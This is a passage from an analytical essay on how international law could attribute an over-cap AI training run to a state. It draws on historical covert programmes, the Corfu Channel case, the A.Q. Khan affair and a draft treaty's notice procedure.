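The strict test therefore seems better for all three, as long as the assessor applies it to the training run as a whole and not to every technical decision within it. The useful evidence is who chose the run's size, who could start or stop it, and whether an official ever used that power.

### Defending conduct and adopting it

A state that had no part in a training run can still become responsible for it afterwards under Article 11 if it clearly and unequivocally acknowledges the run and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, Iran was at first responsible only for its inaction. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on Washington, and other Iranian authorities complied. The ICJ held that this made the continuing occupation an act of Iran.

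A state can adopt conduct without formally saying so. After a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group". The Commission cites the capture and Eichmann's later trial in Israel as a possible case of adoption. It adds that later adoption can establish the state's responsibility when it is unclear whether the state gave the original orders. This makes Article 11 useful against a government that uses volunteers or private firms to deny its involvement.

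Governments often defend their companies without adopting what they did, as in the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and a neutral technique and threatened to respond if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

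Chinese officials had taken a similar line in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

None of this amounts to adoption. The ministries defended a technique that developers use in many countries but denied the particular misconduct, and a government can hardly adopt conduct that it says did not happen. The threat to retaliate shows that Beijing wants to protect its companies, as most governments do. The Commission notes that states often approve of conduct in a general way without assuming responsibility for it.

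The American accusation doesn't satisfy Article 8 either. A state's awareness of conduct is relevant to a duty to prevent it, but doesn't amount to direction. CyberScoop reported that the US agencies inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including company and government records, and found that Beijing encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distil American models. Companies could still make their own decisions under such a policy. Even if the conduct were attributable to China, an accuser would have to name an international obligation that it broke. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and breaking an American company's terms of use does not breach a treaty.

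If A's trade minister said that large training runs were normal business and that foreigners were persecuting a successful company, A would be in much the same position as China. A's position would be different if the minister called the model a national asset and said that A would finish training it whatever the treaty required.

### The bank loan in the example case

On the original facts, no article attributes the conduct to A. The parent and the subsidiary are private companies with no public powers. The bank is separate from its owner, and lending is commercial work. Nobody has produced an instruction, and A has not adopted the conduct as its own. The table changes one fact at a time and keeps each earlier change.

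| New fact | Is the loan A's act? | Is the run A's act? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | No |
| The finance ministry told the bank to lend | Yes, because A used its ownership to get this result | No, because A only paid |
| The ministry received monthly reports on the run | Yes | No, but A knew and had to act |
| The ministry made the loan conditional on a model that nobody could train below the cap | Yes | Arguably, because the excess was part of the task |
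| An official told the parent to start the run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and it did | Yes | Yes, under Article 8 |

If the loan in the second row is A's act, A has funded the run, which is a breach if the treaty forbids states to fund such training. But funding the run doesn't make A the trainer. The Commission's general rule on aid and assistance doesn't make A responsible for the training either, because it concerns help that one state gives to another state's wrongful act, and the borrower here is a private firm.

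The official's order can also come partway through the run. Suppose the firm had planned the run alone and wanted to abandon it after 30 days because the results were poor, but an official of A ordered it to continue. At about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, the remaining 43 days would use roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times the cap. A would be responsible for those 43 days even though it had nothing to do with the first 30.

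A firm's act can also count as the state's even if the state never ordered it. Suppose the original facts hold, inspectors discover the run after it has ended, and A's government takes the model, declares it the product of a national effort and refuses to give it up. That would probably satisfy Article 11. The Commission sees good reason to backdate an unqualified adoption, so A could become responsible for all 73 days. The case would be weaker if ministries only bought access to the model, because a customer doesn't normally accept responsibility for how a supplier made the product.

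## Telling a state programme from a private business

If A's officials ordered the training run, the best proof is probably in files that A controls. An assessor who can't get those files can still examine the firm's money, staff, suppliers and products to judge whether it behaves like a business. Governments have hidden forbidden work behind companies and civilian agencies before. The four cases below are not very encouraging, because most of the exposure came from insiders or exiles, and ordinary firms show many of the same signs.

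| Case | Who paid | Who gave orders | Cover | How outsiders learned | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IvS, The Hague | German shipyards, with secret navy subsidies | German naval officers | Submarine design for foreign navies | The Allies captured navy files in 1945, after a near miss in 1927 | 23 years |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | The defence ministry | Army generals | Civilian medicines and vaccines | A defector, in 1989 | 15 years |
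| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | Almost certainly the state | Iran's nuclear officials | A watch factory | An exile group, in 2003 | About 6 years |
| i-Soon, China (alleged) | Police and intelligence bureaus, as customers | The bureaus, for some of the work | Information security | Leaked files, in 2024 | About 8 years |

### How the covers worked and failed

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines after the First World War. In 1922 three German shipyards founded IvS (Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, or engineering office for shipbuilding) as a Dutch company, which kept their designers in practice. IvS was a cover, but it was also a genuine business that designed submarines for Turkey and Finland. The German navy later based its own boats on some of these designs.

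The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based largely on captured German records, traces the subsidies to Captain Walther Lohmann, who managed the navy's secret funds from 1923 to 1927. The funds totalled almost $30 million, mostly from the sale of scrapped warships. Lohmann chose the only auditor, who had no authority to question what the money was for. IvS kept in touch with navy headquarters through a shell company called Mentor Bilanz.

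Lohmann's other ventures exposed him. He had put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company with a capital of about $1 million, and it still lost money. Kurd Wenkel, a financial reporter at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, began to suspect that it had official support. A resentful former director told him about the loans, and Wenkel checked the story and published it in August 1927. But he thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right. A Communist deputy told parliament that Lohmann was involved in building submarines in Spain, but mixed this with wild allegations, and the foreign press missed the treaty violation. The CIA article suggests that Paris and London may have preferred to ignore the violation.

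Erich Raeder, who led the German navy from 1928, told interrogators in 1945 that the navy had its submarines developed "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland". In the transcript, in The Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 325* (1998), he agreed that the navy had tried to keep to the letter of the Treaty of Versailles while avoiding its limits.

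The cabinet's role in Germany's secret naval rearmament changed over time. Scherff's *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*, an outline that the history site PHDN reproduces from the Nuremberg record, says the work was done "behind the back of the Reich Government" until the scandal, and with its "tacit approval" from 1928. By 1933 the government was managing the programme itself, according to *Extracts from a book on the German navy's operations* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history by a naval captain. Scherff's outline seems to understate the cabinet's early role, since the defence minister seems to have given Lohmann a free hand. The cabinet's ignorance would have made little legal difference, because the navy was an organ of the state. But an assessor should date every piece of evidence, since a government can go from not knowing about a programme to directing it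 while the company's name stays the same.

Biopreparat was a state body that disguised its purpose, not its ownership. The Soviet Union created it in 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and made real medicines alongside its work on germ weapons. Every Soviet drug factory received state funding and answered to officials, so a better clue to Biopreparat's purpose was that army generals ran it.

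In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, but in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described one ten times larger than they had thought. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed this after leaving for the United States in 1992. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate the importance of what they know, but these two accounts supported each other, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that same year.

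Kalaye Electric passed for a watch factory, but from 1997 to 2002 Iran used it to assemble and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). The main reason to think the state paid for this work is that it had moved there from the Tehran Nuclear Research Center, a state laboratory.

An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site in February 2003. Iranian officials told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. The IAEA (2003) noted that Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that only made parts, so whether Iran should have declared the site depended on whether anyone had used nuclear material there. According to an IAEA account quoted by MideastWeb, officials kept inspectors out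 of one building in March, saying that it was a storeroom and that they had no keys. They refused environmental sampling until August, and by then had removed equipment and moved internal walls.

The IAEA reported that the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, eight months after the exiles named the site, Iran admitted that it had tested equipment there with uranium gas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. A data centre presents a similar problem, since a lawful cluster may be running an unlawful job. With eight months' warning, an operator could probably delete the traces of a training run more thoroughly than Iran cleaned its workshop.

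i-Soon didn't hide that it existed. Sichuan's provincial government named it one of the "top 30" information-security companies in 2021, Krebs on Security reported. Paganini (2024), in *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities*, described how an analyst in Taiwan noticed internal files that someone had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An American indictment followed in March 2025.

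According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, at least 43 bureaus of China's intelligence and police ministries bought from i-Soon, which charged them $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Bureaus allegedly requested some hacks, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. The ten defendants, two of them police officers, were all at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes this market as giving the Chinese government "a layer of plausible deniability". These accusations come from a rival government, but the leaked files, which outside experts considered genuine, support the general picture.

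### Created, captured or selling

Biopreparat was a creation of the state, and Kalaye Electric probably was too, in all but name. Such bodies have no business interests of their own, so once an accuser has shown that a firm is one of them, its work should be fairly easy to attribute to the state under the control tests.

A captured firm starts as a business, and the state later gains the power to redirect it. Lohmann bought a controlling interest in a Berlin bank in 1925 and used it to finance his projects. A year later he bought the Casper Aircraft Company outright, to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign warplanes. Capture is harder to prove than creation because the firm usually keeps some of its old business, and it can point to real orders from before the takeover as evidence that it is private. An assessor should look for the date when the firm's work changed and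 for anyone who left or complained around then. Private bankers still held shares in Lohmann's bank, and their anger at its losses worried the cabinet in 1927.

i-Soon, if the indictment is right, was a seller. Each bureau could be responsible for the hacks it requested. The case is much weaker for hacks that i-Soon did on speculation, even if a bureau later bought the results. An AI firm could work the same way, by training a model above the cap in the hope that a ministry would pay for it.

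IvS doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Private shipyards founded it, the navy subsidised it and foreign navies were its customers. The most useful question in mixed cases like this is who would have lost money if the work had failed. i-Soon bore the cost itself when it stole something that no bureau wanted, but the German government had to ask parliament for the money when Phoebus couldn't repay its guaranteed loans.

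### The signs, and ordinary firms that show them

A company whose income doesn't cover its costs must be getting money from somewhere else, and Wenkel was right to find that interesting in 1927. In AI, however, losses alone are almost useless for identifying a state programme. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of less than $4 billion, and private investors were eager to give it more. Several Chinese cities put money into the model developer Zhipu in March 2025, much as they had earlier invested in makers of electric cars and display panels. Losses become suspicious when whoever covers them gets no shares, interest or product that an ordinary investor or customer would want.

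Even then, a firm may be losing money for reasons of its own. The arms maker Krupp, which also owned one of the shipyards behind IvS, told the German high command in 1940 that it had kept its weapons skills alive from 1918 to 1933 "without government orders" and at a cost of several hundred million marks. Prosecutors quoted the document in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947). Krupp was asking for higher prices at the time, so it had a motive to exaggerate its sacrifice. The prosecutors also quoted a former chancellor, Joseph Wirth, who recalled releasing considerable state funds to Krupp for the same purpose. Both accounts may be partly true. Prosecutors had the firm's own files and still found conflicting accounts of who paid, so an outsider should not expect to establish more reliably who is covering an AI laboratory's losses.

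Staff who move between a firm and a ministry are a weak sign of a state programme, for similar reasons. Many IvS employees had served in the German navy, but anyone hiring submarine experts in the 1920s would have hired naval men. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and regulators commonly recruit from the companies they oversee. Engineers who work at the firm while a ministry still pays them, or who return to a government post with their seniority intact, are harder to explain as ordinary hiring. But even a government salary doesn't prove that the state is responsible for what someone does. Bosnia could not attribute officers' acts to Yugoslavia just by showing that Yugoslavia paid them.

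Privileged access would be a much weaker sign of a state programme in AI than it was in Iran's nuclear programme. Kalaye Electric, ostensibly a watchmaker, tested its centrifuges with 1.9 kg of uranium gas imported from China, which an ordinary business could not have bought. Thousands of firms can buy advanced chips and electricity, and governments openly make them cheaper for some. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. An assessor should compare what the firm received with the published terms. A discount open to any qualifying firm is industrial policy, but that would not explain an exemption from declaring the cluster, or chips diverted from customers ahead of the firm in the queue.

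Diplomatic help can also point to a state programme. *Faced with an Alternative* (Ilmjärv 2007) found that in 1933 Germany was anxious for Estonia to order two submarines from IvS. Governments often lobby for their own exporters, but IvS was supposed to be Dutch. It would be just as odd for diplomats from country A to press country C to find data-centre space for a company from country B.

Secrecy beyond commercial need is weak evidence of a state programme, because any firm that breaks the cap for its own profit will also hide the run. Lawful developers are secretive too. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size or training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety, and an American laboratory with a classified defence contract must keep parts of its work secret by law. It matters more whom the firm hid from. A firm that lied to its own regulator was probably not working for that regulator,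 although it may have been working for someone else in the same government, as IvS was. If the regulator knew about the cluster and had instructions to leave it alone, the state was hiding it.

Checking for a visible product would have exposed at most one of the four firms. IvS sold submarine designs, Biopreparat made medicines and i-Soon had a catalogue of hacking tools. The exception might have been Kalaye Electric, which an inspector could have asked to show its watches and name its customers. Genuine AI businesses can also go a long time without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in June 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without releasing a product. A stronger sign is that a firm finishes a costly model and neither sells nor uses it, while a ministry has a copy.

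Several of these signs would also appear in American defence contracting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A foreign assessor could point to state money, secret work and former officials on the staff, but all three are consistent with a company selling software to its government. The assessor should be equally careful with a Chinese laboratory that has a city government among its shareholders, because counting a sign against one country's firms and not another's would only reflect the assessor's own suspicions.

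Another sign is how the government treats the firm after exposure. A government that had been deceived would normally want to punish the firm. The German cabinet instead pressed the *Berliner Tageblatt* into silence and retired Lohmann on a reduced pension, partly because a court-martial might have revealed the treaty violations. Iranian officials spent months obstructing inspectors to protect a supposed watch factory. Governments also defend companies out of pride or to save jobs, so a hostile press statement is a weak sign of a state programme compared with helping to remove evidence.

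### The programmes nobody has found

All of these signs come from exposed programmes, which may differ from those that stayed secret. Lohmann attracted attention because he was bad at business. If he had kept to submarines and aircraft and not invested in films and bacon, Wenkel would have had no story. A modestly profitable firm with a quiet state customer and no resentful ex-directors might show none of these signs and never be exposed.

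Four cases would be a very small sample even if they had been chosen at random. A feature that only half of all state programmes have would still appear in all four about one time in sixteen. The times in the table are also biased, almost certainly downwards, because the table excludes programmes that are still secret. Even so, the shortest is about thirty times as long as the 73-day run in the example.

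There is also no proper comparison group. To judge how strongly a sign points to a state programme, an assessor would need to know how many ordinary firms show it, and nobody has investigated a large set of innocent AI companies as thoroughly as prosecutors and historians investigated these four. Until someone does, the absence of signs should reassure an assessor only a little. Before the leak, for example, an outsider would have seen i-Soon as a security company with products, customers and an official commendation.

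### Scoring the firm in the example

The table gives the firm in A a score from 0 to 2 on each sign. A 0 means the fact is what one would expect from a private firm breaking the cap, a 1 means it fits a state programme about as well, and a 2 means it is hard to explain as private business. The table leaves the score open where the assessor has no information, because a 0 would wrongly count in the firm's favour.

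| Sign | What the assessor knows | Score | What would justify a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state covers the costs | A state-owned bank lent the money, on unknown terms | 1 | A ministry's guarantee, or no real prospect of repayment |
| Staff shared with the state | Nothing | Open | Engineers on a ministry's payroll |
| Privileged access | The subsidiary rented chips from a company in C | 0 | Officials from A arranged the lease |
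| Unusual secrecy | Nobody declared the run | 0 | A's regulator had instructions not to ask |
| No visible product | The run has only just come to light | Open | A ministry holds the only copy of an unsold model |
| Protection after exposure | A has not yet reacted | Open | Officials help to delete logs or move staff |

The firm scores 1 out of a possible 6 on the signs the assessor can judge, and three other signs remain open. That isn't enough to call the run a state programme. Nothing suggests that A created or captured the firm, and if A was involved at all, it may have been only a lender or a future customer. The score is a guide to what to investigate next, not a probability.

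The loan file is the place to start, but even a ministry's guarantee might not show that ministers knew about the training run. Lohmann got his superiors to guarantee a loan to Phoebus by assuring them that another company would bear any loss, then signed two more guarantees himself in the name of the Reich.

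## Testing a state's claim that it did not know

If the training run remains the firm's own act, the case against A or C depends largely on what each government knew. A denial alone does not settle that question, so an assessor needs a way to test it. The leading precedent for such a test is a case about sea mines.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the Albanian coast. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there. Britain insisted that its ships had a right to pass, and on 22 October it sent four warships through, partly to see how Albania would react. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel. The navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked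 it in 1945, so somebody had laid the mines recently.

Britain made three arguments against Albania in *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949). The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Britain offered almost no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers a few days before the explosions, but the court found this too weak for "a charge of such exceptional gravity", and it never established who laid the mines. Britain won on its third argument, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. An accuser may therefore be able to show that a state knew of a covert training run without proving who ordered it.

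The court did not presume that Albania knew what happened in its waters just because it controlled them. That control did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal comment, contrasts this with a presumption that would have made Albania prove it had not been negligent. But the court held that a state asked for an explanation can't just say it did not know. It may have to describe, up to a point, how it used the means it had to find out. Because a victim usually can't investigate on another state's territory, the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence, as long as the inferences from it left "no room for reasonable doubt".

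Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May, demanded that foreign ships ask permission and sometimes fired on them. Its look-outs had orders to report every movement. After the sweep, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield, although laying mines there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not.

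The rest of the evidence concerned what the look-outs could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts ran a test at the site. On a moonless night, observers at one of the look-out posts heard a small blacked-out motor ship at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The experts concluded that a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying, and the court found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

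A state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice found that Albania had breached this duty by warning nobody about the mines in its waters. The court accepted that the mines might have been laid only the night before, when a general notice to shipping might have been too late. But Albanian look-outs had reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn the ships.

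The court found for Britain but also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines without consent, although the sweep had produced much of the evidence. A government that broke into C's data centre to prove that C knew of the run might likewise win its case and still be held responsible for the break-in.

### What counts as knowing

A state has actual knowledge if its officials were aware of the facts. An accuser can prove this with a document or a witness, or by inference, as in the *Corfu Channel* case. A state has constructive knowledge if it should have known the facts, whether or not its officials did. The International Court of Justice applied that standard to Serbia in the Bosnian genocide case. Deliberate avoidance lies between the two, when officials suspect something but avoid confirming it so that they can later deny knowing.

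Many national courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, but international law has no settled rule like this for states. In practice, the accuser has to show that officials received a warning and chose not to follow it up. For example, a regulator that cancels an inspection the day after a tip is avoiding knowledge. If the regulator never received a tip and had no inspectors, it may only be negligent, and the case against the government then depends on how well the government should have supervised its firms.

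Under a strict rule of actual knowledge, a government is safer if it doesn't look. Albania lost largely because it kept such a close watch. If it had posted no look-outs, Britain would have found it much harder to prove that the Albanian government knew. A rule of constructive knowledge, which covers what a state should have known, removes most of this advantage, but UNIDIR says states still disagree about the level of knowledge required, at least in cyberspace.

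The look-out test also works less well for data centres than for minefields. Anyone who saw ships laying mines in a busy strait knew that something was wrong, but a person who saw the building in C would know only that it was a data centre, and 5 MW is an unremarkable load for one. The assessor therefore has to ask separately whether C knew about the cluster, that it was training a model, and that the run would exceed the cap. C very probably knew about the cluster, since somebody connected it to the grid, but that does not show that C knew about the run.

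The closest modern standard comes from a United Nations expert group on security in cyberspace. According to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021), the group had 25 members and adopted its report by consensus. Under one of its voluntary norms, a state that "is aware of or is notified in good faith" of a wrongful cyber operation coming from or through its territory should take all appropriate steps that are reasonably available and feasible to detect, investigate and address the operation.

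This standard is fairly generous to host states. The group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. A state that lacks the means to act may ask other governments or companies for help, and a notice doesn't by itself show that the state is responsible. But the notified state should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. This seems a better starting point for computing than the look-out test, because officials can seldom see what a machine is doing, and an accuser can inform the state through a notice instead of having to prove that it already knew.

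### A.Q. Khan's two businesses

The best-known modern claim of ignorance concerns Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) describes how Khan left a Dutch enrichment plant in the 1970s, reportedly with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints. Pakistan then bought what it needed through embassies, front companies and false end users. One of Khan's main suppliers claimed to have worked with perhaps 1,000 European companies.

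The state authorised, supported and paid for this buying, but Khan had great freedom in how he did it. He later used the same contacts to sell. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, say the first major sale was to Iran in 1987. In the mid-1990s the network sent Iran two containers of P1 centrifuges, a model that Pakistan had replaced. Libya began buying surplus P1s in 1997 and then ordered 10,000 of the newer P2 machines, which could have produced enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The network planned to make the P2s outside Pakistan. It also gave Libya a nearly complete set of drawings for a nuclear weapon.

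Investigators know much less about North Korea. Khan travelled there, and North Koreans visited his laboratories until at least 2001. Pakistan said the visits concerned conventional weapons.

Western intelligence agencies detected signs of these sales from the late 1980s. When American officials raised them, Pakistan usually denied everything, and Washington was unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change Pakistan's answer. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme in December and described what it had bought. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, recalled telling Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, early in 2004 that Washington would go public within weeks. Pakistan soon had Khan in custody.

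On 2 February a Pakistani official told reporters that the government had not authorised the transfers and that investigators blamed a lapse in security, RFE/RL (2004) reported. Two days later Khan confessed on television, in English. He said there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004). In the full text of his statement, he also said that his subordinates had acted in good faith on his instructions. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan passed on information from its own investigation but let no outsider interview Khan, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could only send him written questions.

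### Lone profiteer, state policy or both

Pakistan said that Khan had acted alone, and some of the evidence supports this. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that John Bolton, a senior US arms-control official, told Congress in March 2004 that Washington had "no evidence" that the top levels of Pakistan's government were involved, although other officials might have been. Khan also had a financial motive. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, said that Khan had reportedly received $100 million from Libya. Fitzpatrick also told Dawn that his team had not concluded that Pakistan sold the technology to pay for its own weapons.

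The confession is weak evidence because the man who made it was in custody and asking for a pardon from the government he cleared. This made it close to the opposite of an admission against the state's own interest.

Others thought the sales were state policy, or at least known to the army. Their case is mostly inference, and nobody outside Pakistan has produced an official order to make the sales. Stephen Blank wrote in RUSI's *The Khan network* that few observers believed the army was unaware, given its tight control over national security. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani nuclear scientist confesses to sharing secrets* (2004) reported a prediction by the Pakistani columnist Ayaz Amir that the world would suspect the "knowledge or connivance" of senior officers. North Korea is the strongest example. Pakistan had bought missiles from it, possibly in return for help with enrichment,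 though the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto said that Pakistan paid cash. Albright and Hinderstein consider North Korea the customer that the government was most likely to have known about or approved.

A dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the IISS in 2007 concluded that Khan was both an official and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". Dawn reported that the institute's director, John Chipman, placed Khan's buying for Pakistan at the official end of the range and his sales to Libya, which were almost exclusively private, at the other. The dossier still faulted the government, which "should have known" what such an important official was doing. Mian suggested that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask so that they could deny everything if Washington confronted them.

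The middle view fits the evidence best and agrees with a 2005 thesis by Christopher Clary, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised. Clary traced the sales network to part of Pakistan's own procurement network and described the result as outside state control. On this view, Pakistan may have known about sales to some customers but not others.

The *Corfu Channel* reasoning supports a fairly strong inference that Pakistan knew about the retired centrifuges sent to Libya, but only a weak one for most of the later Libyan order. The retired centrifuges had to leave a secret military programme, and it is hard to see how guards and stock-keepers missed them. Parts that a workshop in Malaysia made and shipped through Dubai did not pass any Pakistani guards. Neither inference shows how high in the government the knowledge went, but state responsibility may not require that a minister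 knew.

Khan also headed a state laboratory, which made the lack of authorisation less important than Pakistan implied. If he sold Pakistan's centrifuges in that role, Pakistan might have been responsible for the sale even if he had exceeded his orders and nobody above him knew. The managers of the firm in A are not officials, so ignorance would protect A better than it protected Pakistan.

### Why nobody pressed Pakistan harder

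The United States repeatedly wanted Pakistan's help for other purposes. It cut off aid over the enrichment programme in April 1979, then offered to waive the sanctions nine months later, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. It imposed sanctions again after the Soviet troops had left, and lifted them in 2001 to win Pakistan's support for its own war in Afghanistan.

The United States showed similar restraint after Khan's confession. According to VOA, the White House said that it appreciated Pakistan's efforts and that Pakistan should decide whether to prosecute him. Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni (2005) wrote in *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* that the administration appeared largely to have accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officers see Khan. Meanwhile, the administration was seeking about $698 million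 in aid to Pakistan for the 2006 financial year, part of a five-year package worth $3 billion. RUSI linked the restraint to the need for Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

Bolton's statement to Congress may have been accurate, but an administration that needed Musharraf had little reason to look for evidence against him. If A were an important ally or supplied most of a rival's chips, other governments might accept its denial for reasons unrelated to its truth.

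The Khan affair is a poor legal precedent because no court tested Pakistan's claim that it did not know about the sales. No judge decided what Pakistan should have known or drew a conclusion from its refusal to let outsiders question Khan. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales could not put it in breach of that treaty, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 only after Khan had confessed.

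### How formal notice changes the claim

For years, Pakistan could easily deny vague complaints. It acted when its accusers had a seized cargo as evidence and set a deadline. A treaty can make it routine to present specific evidence and set a deadline for a response.

Under Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party with a concern notifies the other state and shares the concern with the head of the treaty's technical body and with its Executive Council. The notified state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Because the treaty's officials have a copy, the state can't later claim that the message never arrived. The drafters based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and shortened the deadline because AI development moves quickly.

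The difference matters in the example case, where the cluster performs about 1.37 × 10²³ FLOP a day:

| Time allowed | Training done meanwhile | Share of the 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 21% |
| 5 days | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 68% |
| 10 days | 1.37 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 137% |

With ten days to reply, a state could let an entire unlawful run finish before it had to say anything. Five days is better, but still long for a larger cluster. The draft also doesn't specify whether the five days start with the notice or with the acknowledgement, and counting from the acknowledgement could add a day and a half.

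Notice proves that the state knows of an allegation, and how much more it proves depends on the details. C learns almost nothing from a letter saying that "illegal training may be taking place in your country". If the letter includes the address, the tenant's name and a record of the power use, C can check the allegation, and if it doesn't, it is choosing not to know. Accusers will often want to withhold such details to protect their intelligence sources, as Washington may have done with Pakistan, but the notice then proves little more than that the state knows of the allegation.

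Rivals could also abuse the procedure by sending speculative notices, so that if a training run were discovered later, the state would appear to have ignored a warning. The UN group's "good faith" condition is a reasonable answer. A vague notice should oblige a state to ask for details, but not to search all its data centres.

### States A and C before and after notice

Suppose another party notifies A and C on day 20 of the run. The notice gives the data centre's address, the subsidiary's name and evidence that engineers at the parent firm are logging in. By then the cluster has performed about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well over the cap.

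| | State A (home) | State C (host) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge before notice | No sign of it, unless an official learned what the loan was for | Probably of the data centre, but not of the run |
| Constructive knowledge before notice | If A should have asked its firms about training abroad | If ordinary checks on large tenants would have exposed the run |
| Deliberate avoidance before notice | If a ministry had a warning about the firm and dropped it | If the inspectors had orders to skip the site |
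| After notice | Must question the parent and look at the bank's loan file | Must visit the site and find out what the chips are doing |

Before day 20, neither state fails the *Corfu Channel* test on the known facts. A firm could easily rent 4,000 chips and train on them without either government learning of the run. The state bank's knowledge, like its loan, isn't automatically attributed to A. If a bank manager had told the finance ministry about the model, A's position would be much worse.

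After day 20, C can no longer explain its ignorance by saying it has only two inspectors, because one inspector is enough to visit a single address, even if two can't watch every data centre in the country. If C really can't interpret the logs, it can ask the treaty's technical body for help, and a refusal to ask would be hard to explain.

A prompt denial isn't enough. Following the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a useful reply would describe what the government did to find out, including whom it questioned, which records it read and when. Suppose A replies on day 25 that it asked the parent, checked the log-ins and found nothing, when in fact the firm had falsified them. A would be wrong about the facts, but its claim that it did not know could be accepted. If A replies only that it has full confidence in a respected national company, the claim should be rejected, because A had the means to check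 and did not use them.

C's reply is also evidence of what it knew before the notice. The court inferred what Albania had known from what it did after the explosions. If C protests about foreign spying but shows no interest in a cluster that somebody hid from C's own regulator, it is behaving much as Albania did. This evidence is weaker than in Albania's case, since governments also resent false accusations, but it would support other signs that C already knew.

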